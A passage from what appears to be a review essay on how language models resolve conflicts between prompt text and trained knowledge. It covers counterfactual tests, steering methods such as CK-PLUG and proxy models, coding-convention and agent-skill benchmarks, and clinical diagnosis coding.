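| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Title and abstract, result reversed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| The same, with the real DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A model that had memorised every trial but did not use the abstracts would have scored zero in the last two rows, so these models clearly used the abstracts.

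Removing the abstract isn't enough by itself to show which source a model follows. In the title-only row, accuracy was still 0.79 to 0.88, and few titles can have given the result away, since only 13 needed editing. The models may have recognised some trials, or they may have inferred that a trial succeeded because the drug later became standard treatment. Yet when the abstract gave a different result, they followed the abstract.

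The DOI result is weak evidence that the models remember the trials. For Gemini and Claude, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.69, which includes the 0.584 they would score by always giving the same answer. Only GPT-5.2 clearly did better, and it may not have remembered the trials either, because a DOI can reveal the publisher, journal and year, and some journals may print more successful trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest testing this by swapping DOIs between trials. They also interpret the slightly lower scores in the last row as a sign that identifiers occasionally compete with the text. The drop is one point, or two or three trials, so I would attribute it to chance until someone replicates it.

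GPT-5.2 and Gemini did better on the altered abstracts than on the originals, perhaps because the edits stated the results more plainly. The audit therefore shows that models follow a blatant contradiction, but it is weaker evidence of how they handle a vague or partial one.

### Why studies disagree

Other researchers have found models far more likely to keep to their trained answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two well-known results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

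Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the text. If someone changes only the name, the rest of the passage still describes the original person, and the model can detect the mismatch. This explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it directly, and the two studies also used different models.

The nearest test is *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, with a median rise in probability of 0.19 (range 0.01 to 0.57). But this change alone seldom produces a gap as large as the one between the two older studies.

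### What the task requires

In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze attribute earlier results to the choice of task. Most earlier studies had models answer questions about a passage, where following the passage is correct. Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied the task, asking models to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage only, answer from memory only, or report both views.

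The researchers first identified the answer each of six models gave consistently, by asking it to confirm one answer and reject the alternative under several wordings. They then paired each question with a passage that supported the model's answer, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answers that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on the Martian moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars caused them, and an absurd one is that a dance party did.

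Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy. On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage, yet its score fell from 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it was supposed to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones.

These questions came from datasets in which real sources disagree. One question is about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, for which one source suggests fishing and another suggests fields such as IT and medicine. A model that changes its answer here has failed to follow the instruction, but it has not necessarily replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The 33.7% is therefore less alarming than it would be if the passages had given wrong drug doses.

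Sun and colleagues also found that a language model used to mark a counterfactual test can draw on its own knowledge and penalise answers for following the altered text. They had GPT-4o mark 50 answers against a reference and compared its marks with those of two people. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 between the two people. In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache and the answer repeated this. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong, although its instructions were to judge only whether the answer matched the reference. One-word answers avoid this problem because a simple program can check them.

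### How well the model knows the fact

A model should be harder to sway about facts it knows well. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark that pairs questions with altered passages, gave an early indication of this. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026), models followed outside evidence more readily when their own belief was weak.

Jeripity Venkata tested the idea on newer models with 450 questions about films, books and similar subjects, sorted into three groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each model saw a one-sentence false claim before the question. In another version, the model answered the question first and saw the claim only in the next turn of the conversation. Another test, with 100 questions, used a prompt that told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers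 that followed the false claim.

| Model | Claim alone | After answering first: obscure subjects | After answering first: famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

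When the prompt contained only the claim, fame made almost no difference except with Llama, but it mattered once the model had already given an answer. Telling GPT-5.5 in the same turn what it had said earlier had little effect, and it still followed the claim 98.2% of the time. Tests of how a chat assistant behaves mid-conversation should therefore use an actual conversation.

Some of this apparent deference comes from a lack of knowledge. Without any text, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 40%, so the models often had no correct answer for the text to override. When reminded in the same turn of its earlier answer, Llama followed the false claim on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. For GPT-5.5, the two figures were almost identical, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its deference.

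Fouilhé and colleagues found a less consistent pattern, with 17 of their 31 models answering from memory more often for countries that people write about more. This effect disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. One explanation they offer is that models trained on enough text store even rare facts firmly. Capital cities are also an easy subject, and the effect might have reappeared in questions about obscure court rulings.

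The results confirmed that larger models tend to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the share of remembered answers. But the smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models couldn't correctly name the author of any book, even without a false claim in the prompt. Small models often appear to favour the prompt over memory because they never learned the answer.

### Wording and irrelevant text

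The wording of a request can change which source a model follows, which makes it hard to label a model "stubborn" or "deferential". Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false statement in the prompt but varied how they asked for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

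Irrelevant text between the statement and the question also had large effects. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells raised the rate at which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the rate in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by up to 28 points for Qwen3 and 39 for Ministral. The effect of post-training also varied between models. In the study by Kim and colleagues, instruction tuning had made Pythia follow the prompt more, but the instruction-tuned Ministral models gave remembered answers 21 points more often than their base versions.

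A text in the prompt can keep a model from using what it knows, even when the text contradicts nothing. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called EchoQA to study this. They kept only facts that a model had already answered correctly, so lack of knowledge could not explain a wrong answer. Then they added texts that supported the fact, contradicted it, were unrelated to it, or supplied a second fact that the model needed to combine with the first. The questions were multiple-choice and included "unknown" as an option.

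In one test, models were given irrelevant text and told to answer factual questions using their own knowledge as well as the text. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 50% of the questions, Llama 3.1-70B to 55% and Qwen2-7B to 81%. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason before answering, answered "unknown" to only 6%.

Questions that require combining two facts are closer to professional work. Suppose a hospital's policy says what to give patients who are allergic to penicillins, and a nurse asks about a patient allergic to amoxicillin. If the policy doesn't mention that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the model has to supply that fact. On biology questions of this kind, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 36% of the time with no text, 60% with half of the necessary information in the prompt, and 8% with all of it. Cheng and colleagues read 200 answers in which Llama 3.1-70B had failed only after seeing the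 text. In 93.5% of them, the model had relied on the text and the answer options, sometimes adding that the information was insufficient.

These models are old, and o1's results suggest that reasoning helps. Either way, a hospital can easily address the problem by stating in its policy any background fact that an answer depends on.

### Shifting reliance with instructions

An operator can tell the model which source to use. In Jeripity Venkata's test, this instruction had a larger effect than fame or the order of the conversation. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false claim essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed it on 6–12% of the questions, Llama on 51% and DeepSeek on 71%.

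This seems inconsistent with GPT-5.2's 33.7% on the memory-only task in *Task Matters*, but the two studies used different models and different texts. Jeripity Venkata used one bare sentence and warned the model that it might be wrong, while Sun and colleagues used passages from real sources and gave no warning. An instruction that protects a model from a crude falsehood may not protect it from a persuasive document.

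Forceful wording is unreliable. Changing "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" raised Mistral-7B's average score across tasks from 45.7% to 49.5% but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45.2% to 30.8%. Asking the model to write down what it knows before answering works better. In EchoQA, this instruction reduced GPT-4o's "unknown" answers from 50% to 0.5% when the prompt contained irrelevant text. But the instruction also required the model to prefer its own knowledge when that conflicted with the prompt, so Cheng and colleagues don't recommend it for practical use.

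Whoever writes the instruction has to choose a source before knowing which one is right. If the pharmacy has limited paracetamol to 3 grams a day on a ward, an assistant told to trust its own knowledge will answer 4 grams, the usual adult maximum.

### CK-PLUG

Other methods work on the probabilities from which the model picks each token. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, propose one called CK-PLUG, which intervenes only where it detects a conflict. At each step, the software computes the model's next-token probabilities twice, with the retrieved text in the prompt and without it. It then compares the entropy H, or uncertainty, of the two distributions:

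Confidence Gain = H(without the text) − H(with the text)

A negative value means that the text made the model less certain. CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict and replaces the score of each candidate token with

new score = α · log p₀ + (1 − α) · (log p₁ − log p₀)

where p₀ is the token's probability without the text and p₁ its probability with the text. The software turns the scores back into probabilities. It considers only the leading candidates from each source, and it leaves tokens with a positive Confidence Gain alone.

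The operator sets α. At 1, only the closed-book probabilities count. At 0, the formula favours the tokens whose probability the text raised most. At 0.5, the log p₀ terms cancel, which leaves half of log p₁. The candidates then keep the order they had with the text, so little changes. Here are made-up numbers for the paracetamol question:

| Next token | Without the policy | With the policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
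|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| "3" | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Another number | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The policy raises the entropy from 0.57 to 1.23 bits, so the Confidence Gain is negative and CK-PLUG steps in.

Bi and colleagues tested this on questions with falsified passages. They counted the answers that matched the model's memory as a share of those that matched either its memory or the passage. For Llama-3-8B, this share was 43.5% without CK-PLUG, 9.9% with it at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. When asked for the capital of the Habsburg Empire and given a passage that named Montreal, the model answered Montreal at α = 0 and Vienna at α = 1. The method works better when it detects conflicts first. When the researchers applied the formula to every token at α = 0, only 53.8% of the answers contained either the true or the false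 answer, compared with 82.4% when they applied it only to tokens where they detected a conflict.

But Confidence Gain measures only the change in certainty, so it can't detect when a text changes the answer while making the model more certain. If the policy had raised "3" to 0.96, the entropy would have fallen to about 0.28 bits and CK-PLUG would not have intervened, even at α = 1. A false passage that made the model certain of a wrong answer would also go uncorrected.

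CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, as H(with the text) divided by the sum of the two entropies. This improved most results slightly. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of general-knowledge questions rose from 45.2% to 46.5%. But the method acts only when the text has raised the entropy, and α is then always above 0.5, so the automatic version can only push answers towards memory. That helps when a passage is bad, but it's a problem when a hospital's policy differs from the textbook and the model should follow the policy.

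### Steering with smaller models

*Proxy-model steering* gets its signal from two other models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, fine-tuned one small model to follow the prompt and another to follow its memory. Each had about a tenth of the parameters of the large model they wanted to steer. At every token, they added the difference between the small models' scores to the large model's:

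steered scores = large model + α · (prompt-follower − memory-follower)

A positive α favours the text, and a negative α favours memory. The large model's weights don't change.

The test used two-option questions. One option was a false answer supported by the text, and the other was the model's original answer. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives harder conflicts more weight. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 42.6 to 89.3 and Llama-3-70B's rose from 38.1 to 66.7. Prompting alone raised the scores to about 52 for Qwen and 53 for Llama. At α = −2, Qwen's score fell 32.8 points below its starting value and Llama's fell 15.9 points below.

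Strong steering damages other abilities. On a sample of MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.1% at α = 2 and to 85.0% at α = −2. The method also needs access to token probabilities. Wang and colleagues used the top five that OpenAI's interface returned for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but Windisch and colleagues could not obtain comparable values from all three of their providers. A hospital that rents a commercial model may therefore be able to influence which source the model follows only through instructions.

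Anyone running an open model can also change its internal activations. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, recorded a model's activations for questions with and without a contradicting passage. They took the average difference at one layer and added a multiple of it to the activations while the model processed a new question. They compared this with the other methods on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the four models.

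| Method | Remembered answers when steering towards memory | Answers from the text when steering towards the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.8% | 46.1% |
| Proxy models | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| CK-PLUG | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Single internal direction | 62.8% | 59.3% |

None of the methods comes close to full control, and the differences between them are smaller than the control any one of them adds. Successful steering also doesn't explain how the model normally chooses between its weights and the prompt. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that an internal direction that can change the answer may play no part when nobody intervenes.

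### What each method costs when the text is wrong

Most of these experiments reward a model for following the source the researcher picked. With proxy models, a score of 89 for following the text means the model endorsed nearly all the false statements. Real documents are only sometimes wrong. For example, a manual may describe an outdated programming interface, or a search may return a misleading legal or medical passage.

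Pham and Tran measured the cost by giving models the same questions with different versions of the supporting facts. In one version the facts were right, in another the key fact was missing, in another it was wrong, and in the last the right and wrong facts appeared together. Their score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with nothing gained or lost for declining to answer. If a share π of the texts that give an answer are right, a method with a fixed rule scores

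S(π) = π · S(right texts) + (1 − π) · S(wrong texts)

With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that followed the text or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 on right texts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. A method that scored 70 on right texts and −65 on wrong ones would average 56.5 if 90% of the texts were right, but only 2.5 if half were. Two methods that started from the model's memory avoided the large negative scores on wrong texts, but they scored only 40 and 1 on right ones.

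Amplifying the text makes this trade worse. AdaCAD pushes answers towards the text, and pushes harder when the text changes the model's predictions more. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 55.7 to 66.8 when the text was right. But when the text was wrong and the model could have answered correctly by itself, the model with AdaCAD gave wrong answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the plain model. The plain model was seldom right in these cases either, but it usually declined to answer. CK-PLUG scored 11.4 over all four versions, compared with 27.5 for the plain model.

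AdaCAD fails because the size of a disagreement between the model and the text doesn't show which one is right. When the text was wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it didn't. The size of the disagreement can still be used to prompt a check.

Pham and Tran therefore add the missing information. Before answering, their system has the model write six sets of notes on what it knows and counts how often each note recurs, since a model repeats what it knows more consistently than what it guesses. A small trained network turns this count and other signals into a confidence score for each note. The operator supplies π, and the system answers only if its best candidate is more likely right than wrong. The system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best alternatives scored 29.4 and 27.5. On ClashEval, it beat CK-PLUG by 12 points with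 the same underlying model.

When the text was wrong but Qwen's weights held the right answer, its notes alone raised accuracy from the plain model's 8.2% to 67.0%.

In medicine, the threshold for answering should be higher than one half. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, that probability is 90%.

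The main experiment set π to the true share of correct texts, which nobody knows in advance. A pharmacist could estimate it by checking a random sample of the passages that the hospital's search system returns, and would have to repeat the check whenever the documents or the search system changed. Even a good estimate helps only if the model knows something about the subject, and Pham and Tran found that their gains disappeared where it didn't. Adjusting π won't catch a misprint in a ward's own dose limit, because the model's weights don't contain the correct figure to compare it with.

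## Testing conventions: project rules in software and coding manuals in hospitals

Conventions are a clean test of where a model's knowledge comes from because they are arbitrary. A model can't deduce a team's naming style, or whether a hospital records a "probable" pneumonia as pneumonia. A model that gets such a rule right has learned it in training, read it in the prompt or guessed it.

A model that guesses will usually pick the common convention, so it can pass the test without knowing the project's rules. A tester should therefore ask about rules that depart from usual practice, such as a Python project's use of `patientId` instead of `patient_id`.

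Conventions also suit the counterfactual test because a changed convention is as valid as the original. If a tester changes a team's naming rule in a document, a model that doesn't follow the new rule has made a mistake. Changing a drug's dose makes the document false, so a model that keeps to the old dose may be right to do so.

A *coding agent* is a model that works in a loop, opening files, editing them and running programs. Removing the style guide from its prompt doesn't hide the project's style, because the agent can still infer it from the existing code. A closed-book test of a project's conventions therefore has to withhold the surrounding code as well.

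### Common style, changed interfaces and house rules

Python's style guide, PEP 8, recommends names like `patient_id`, and a huge amount of public code follows it. A large model almost certainly has that rule in its weights, so pasting it into the prompt should change little.

A library's *interface* is the set of names and arguments that other programs use to call it. If the library's developers rename a function after a model's knowledge cutoff, the weights still encode the old name, learned from years of examples, and the prompt has to override it.

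A single team's own rules usually have to come from the prompt, and they compete only with the model's habit of following common practice.

Developers mix public conventions with project-specific rules when they write instructions for coding agents. Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, catalogued the rule files in 401 open-source projects that use the AI code editor Cursor. Some rules point to PEP 8 or Google's style guide. Others record a change ("No need for 'postcss-import' or 'autoprefixer' anymore") or a house rule, such as always using a particular styling tool. The catalogue covers what developers think a model needs, but Jiang and Nam didn't test whether the rules have any effect. A team can find out by deleting a rule and rerunning the same tasks, and the rules about PEP 8 are probably the first it could drop.

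### When a library changes after training

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested how three small Llama 3 models handle changed interfaces. Each model first solved a set of short Python problems. The researchers then posed each problem again, stating that a function or operator the model had used no longer existed. In another version, they added that a function with a new name did exactly the same job. The table gives the percentage of answers that used only the old form.

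| Statement in the prompt | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function no longer exists | 94.9 | 84.4 | 82.6 |
| A function has a new name | 83.3 | 75.8 | 52.2 |
| An operator no longer exists | 94.7 | 91.9 | 89.4 |

Even the largest model usually ignored the statement. When it had a new name to use, another 13.8% of its answers contained both the old name and the new one, and none of those worked.

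The paper concludes that larger models keep more closely to what they learned. That holds for its questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, but the table shows the opposite for code. Larger models have probably learned the old function more firmly and are also better at following instructions, and in code the second effect seems to be stronger.

Bae and colleagues also suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good, because answers that switched to the new function often failed. Their scoring exaggerates the harm. When a function had been removed without a replacement, any working solution that avoided it counted as following the prompt. When it had a replacement, a solution that used neither function went into a separate category. If every working answer without the old function counts as a success, the 8B model succeeded 14.1% of the time without a replacement and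 19.2% with one. The 3B model succeeded 11.1% and 9.0% of the time, so across the two models naming a replacement did no clear harm.

These statements were also hard to believe. Python still has its basic operators, and a model that keeps using them writes code that runs. Models might have followed a real change to a less famous library more often.

A French test on NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, used newer models and a more realistic set-up. In *Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues renamed every function in the library. One version added a suffix to each name, so `np.mean` became `np.mean_v2`, and the other capitalised the name, giving `np.Mean`. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 family documentation for the "new" library and told them that code that didn't follow it wouldn't run. Some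 of the documentation explained the renaming rule, while the rest only listed the new names and their arguments, so the model had to infer the pattern.

The researchers then ran the code twice. One run used an environment that rejected the old names. For the other, they changed any new names back and used ordinary NumPy. Each model had up to ten attempts per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved under the new names.

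| Model size | Ordinary NumPy | Suffix, rule explained | Suffix, names listed | Capital, rule explained | Capital, names listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 67 | 50 | 36 | 37 | 6 |
| 9B | 74 | 55 | 46 | 47 | 14 |
| 35B | 81 | 73 | 70 | 68 | 36 |

One sentence explaining the rule helped more than a full list of correct names. With capitals and only a list, between 22% and 25% of the problems at all three sizes produced code that would have worked on the old library, so the model could do the task but had reverted to the old names. This almost never happened when a sentence explained the rule.

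Capitals were harder for the models than suffixes. De Bosschere and colleagues suggest that adding the same ending everywhere is easier, or that "_v2" looks more like something found in a real library. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the researchers didn't finish every run. The 35B model attempted only 53 of the 159 problems in one condition and 90 in another. The results also allow ten attempts, so they overstate how well the models would do for a developer who asks once.

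For a team whose library has changed, the lesson is to put the migration notes in the prompt before the reference pages. De Bosschere and colleagues propose having one copy of the model read the new reference and write the rule for a second copy that does the coding. Their results make this plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Teaching a house style by example

A team that has never written down its style can show the model examples instead. In *CL4SE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 8,225 functions from ten large Python projects, along with the developers' description of each function. Five models then wrote their own descriptions, given zero to five examples from the same project.

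Adding a single example to the prompt produced most of the improvement. For OpenAI's open model GPT-Oss-120B, ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with the developers' text, rose from 19.0% to 32.7%. BERTScore, which compares meaning, rose only from 86.0% to 88.0%. The model could already describe what the code did, and it mainly learned the project's phrasing from the example.

Adding more examples then made the results worse. With five, the shared wording fell back to 20.8%, and the other models followed a similar pattern on most measures, though on BLEU, another measure of shared wording, the two Qwen models did slightly better with two examples than with one. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to redundant text. Five descriptions by different developers may also differ in style, which would leave the model with no single pattern to copy.

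Results for code review seemed different. The models had to predict whether a project's maintainers had accepted or rejected a proposed change, using earlier discussions from the same project as examples. Accuracy mostly kept rising as the number of examples increased to five. Qwen3-Max's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 76.9%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the models learning how reviewers reason.

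A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned how often each project accepts changes and little about its standards. In this dataset PyTorch rejected 476 of its 485 changes and Django accepted 239 of 248, so five past decisions from PyTorch will usually all be rejections. A program that always gave each project's more common verdict would be right 86.6% of the time, more often than any of the models. A test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected changes from each project would show whether the models had learned its standards or only its acceptance rate.

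### Two benchmarks of agent skills

Developers also package guidance as *agent skills*. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference pages, which the agent loads into its prompt when a task needs it. Two benchmarks measure what skills add by running the same tasks with and without them, and their results are very different.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 tasks from eight fields on 18 combinations of a model and the agent software around it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 98 public skills for software work, generated ten tasks from each, and ran the tasks on four such combinations.

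| | Li and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Written by people with experience in the field | Generated from the text of each skill |
| Score | Share of runs that pass | Average share of checks passed |
| Without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| With skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |

Part of the difference comes from task selection. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between conditions because they considered such tasks uninformative. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare agents, but it inflates the average benefit of a skill. Han and colleagues did not filter tasks this way, so their average is a better guide to what happens when a developer installs a popular skill.

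The benefit of skills also varies by subject. In SkillsBench, skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models have seen far more relevant text. Even the software engineering gain is much larger than 0.3.

Much of the rest may come from how Han and colleagues wrote their tasks. Each task lists the files to create or change and the criteria the result must meet. If the description already states a convention, the model doesn't need a skill to supply it. Their scoring also makes the effect smaller, because they measure the share of checks passed. A skill that supplies the last missing detail raises that share by only a few points, but in SkillsBench it may turn a failed run into a passed one.

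Han and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills. Four helped and two did harm. At a 5% threshold, about five of 98 skills would reach significance by chance even if none had any effect, so most of these six results deserve little confidence. Two of them do look real. A skill for Viper, a library that reads configuration files, raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3% and helped with all four combinations. A skill on asynchronous Python lowered the score by about 17 points and did harm with all four. With only ten tasks per skill, a useful skill could also easily fail to reach significance.

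With the Viper skill, the models used the expected library in all 40 runs. Without it, they wrote their own configuration reader in half the runs, and it missed some of the required behaviour. The models could program that behaviour, but they didn't know that Viper was the tool to use.

A skill with templates for automated workflows made Claude Haiku 4.5 do worse on a task that asked for four files in a folder named `ci/`. Without the skill, the model put the files there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template that nearly matched the task, but its first line placed the file in `.github/workflows/`, the usual location. With the skill in its prompt, the model followed this detailed example over the task's plain instruction and failed 14 checks.

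A skill's value also depends on what the agent would have done without it. With one testing skill, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4-mini, installed the missing test tools in all ten tasks, compared with four without the skill, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed the tools nearly every time and showed no consistent gain. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the SkillsBench tasks on nine combinations and found that, on 36.8% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of those reversals will be ordinary variation between runs, but a team should still test a skill with the model it uses, and test it again after changing models.

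Length can reduce the benefit of skills, as it did with examples. In SkillsBench, compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length ones 21.5, while the most comprehensive added 0.7. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some never opened what they had written, and some of the advice was wrong but stated confidently. Agents also can't write skills about conventions that are in neither their weights nor their files.

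### Rules that functional tests miss

Most of these scores measure whether the program works. A change can work and still break the project's rules, so these scores can miss much of what written conventions are for.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Jinja, a Python library for generating web pages. Jinja's contribution guide requires a changelog entry for every code change. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added a feature, wrote tests, updated the documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but didn't add a changelog entry. The task description hadn't mentioned the rule, although the guide was in the project's files.

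Many teams put such rules in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read when they start. He and colleagues cite a study in which agents generally followed the instructions in these files but didn't consistently solve more tasks. That would make sense if most of the rules concern things that functional tests don't check.

He and colleagues measured separately whether code followed a project's rules and whether it worked. Before any task begins, their system, RepoNorm, extracts explicit rules from contribution guides and settings files and infers others from the code. In Jinja, for example, it might find that two filters return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty, and propose this as a rule for all filters that reduce a list to one value. It then looks for exceptions. The filter that adds numbers returns zero for an empty list, so the system narrows the rule to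 filters that pick one element. When He and colleagues checked a sample of the rules the system had accepted, 86% were right, so an agent that applied every accepted rule would sometimes apply a wrong one.

They tested the result on 121 tasks from six Python projects. The comparison below covers DeepSeek V4 Flash with no added guidance, with automatically generated project documentation, and with the collected rules.

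| Percentage | No guidance | Documentation | Collected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with rules on tests, documentation, changelogs and style | 33.8 | 34.8 | 49.2 |
| Compliance with rules on behaviour and compatibility | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Tasks passing all functional tests | 59.5 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| Tasks passing those tests and every rule | 3.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 |

General documentation did not change compliance, while a list of rules raised compliance with the contribution rules by 15 points. The model already followed nearly all the behaviour rules, so the list made no difference to those. The gain in working code is less certain, as it just missed statistical significance even before correction for multiple comparisons. Documentation alone also produced nearly as large a gain.

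The agent in the first column could open every file in the project, including the guide with the changelog rule. Its low score shows that a rule helps an agent much less when it is only in the project files than when it is in the prompt.

### When the right source code isn't enough

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It uses 11 software frameworks, most of them created since March 2024, and 25 projects built on them. Models had to write functions from those projects that depend on the framework's particular rules. The benchmark includes the framework's documentation, source code and usage examples, so researchers can test any method of supplying them to a model. Six models working alone solved between 6% and 9% of the tasks, and the best coding agent, Claude Code, solved 34.2%. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

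Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, used this benchmark to study what an agent lacks. The open-source agent OpenHands, using DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the tasks. The researchers then gave it the source code of everything the correct solution relies on, which is the best a search system could have found. This raised the share solved to about 23%, a relative improvement of 19.9%. Next they had the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned about that code. Adding the summaries raised the share to about 24%, a further relative improvement of 4.8%.

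*PRAXIS* attributes the low score to a lack of tacit knowledge, which the developers have in their heads but never record in the files. Such a low score with such a small context gap would normally suggest a capability failure instead.

Its main example is a function that sets up a search engine for documents. The agent's version ran without errors but failed every test, because it broke two unwritten rules. The project wraps each user's query in a fixed template before converting it to numbers for comparison, so the stored documents need the same template, which the agent left out. The project also keeps a shared register of language models, where other components look up the one they should use. The agent passed its model directly to the search engine without registering it, so other components silently fell back on a default.

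Nobody had written down either rule, but the project contains both the code that wraps the queries and the code that looks up the register. A careful programmer could read this code and work out what a new function must do. The two rules are therefore undocumented conventions rather than tacit knowledge in the strict sense.

The remedy in *PRAXIS*, which beat the best competing method by a relative 16.7%, supports this reading. The system deletes the bodies of functions, has the agent write them again, and runs both versions on the same inputs. Where the results differ, the agent works out which rule it missed and records it. The system attaches this note to the relevant code and shows it to any agent that later opens that code. An agent could hardly recover the rules from the project's own code if they existed only in people's heads.

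Still, the agent never looked for a rule about templates or registers, and nothing in its recorded reasoning suggests that it suspected one. A system that waits for the agent to search won't help if the agent sees no reason to. He and colleagues found the same pattern in Tiktoken, a text-processing library. A comment in the existing code explained how to repair certain malformed characters, but an agent that added a new path through the same code left out the repair.

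A tester could separate missing knowledge from missing ability by stating the two rules plainly in the prompt and running the task again. If the agent then passes, it lacked only the rules. Until someone does this across the benchmark, the claim that tacit knowledge explains most of the failures remains a reasonable guess from a sample of cases.

### Diagnosis coding as a public convention

Hospitals have conventions that are just as arbitrary, but theirs are thoroughly documented. After a patient goes home, a *clinical coder* turns the doctor's notes into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Insurers use the codes for payment, and governments use them for statistics. The American version, ICD-10-CM, has more than 70,000 codes, and over a hundred pages of official guidelines explain how to choose and order them. Both the codes and the guidelines are public, and new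 editions take effect every October.

A tester should separate two kinds of knowledge here. The first is knowledge of the code list, such as the fact that "E11.22" stands for type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease. The disease is a medical fact, but its code is arbitrary, and most of the 70,000 codes appear rarely in ordinary text. To test recall, the tester gives the description and asks for the code, closed-book. Scoring the full code and its first three characters separately helps, because a model that answers E11.21 has identified the right disease but the wrong complication, and a claim with that code is still wrong.

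A model's recall of the code list matters less than it seems, because a program can look codes up. A developer can also fine-tune a model on the codes and their descriptions, but this training doesn't cover the rules for choosing a code, and some of the pairs go out of date each October.

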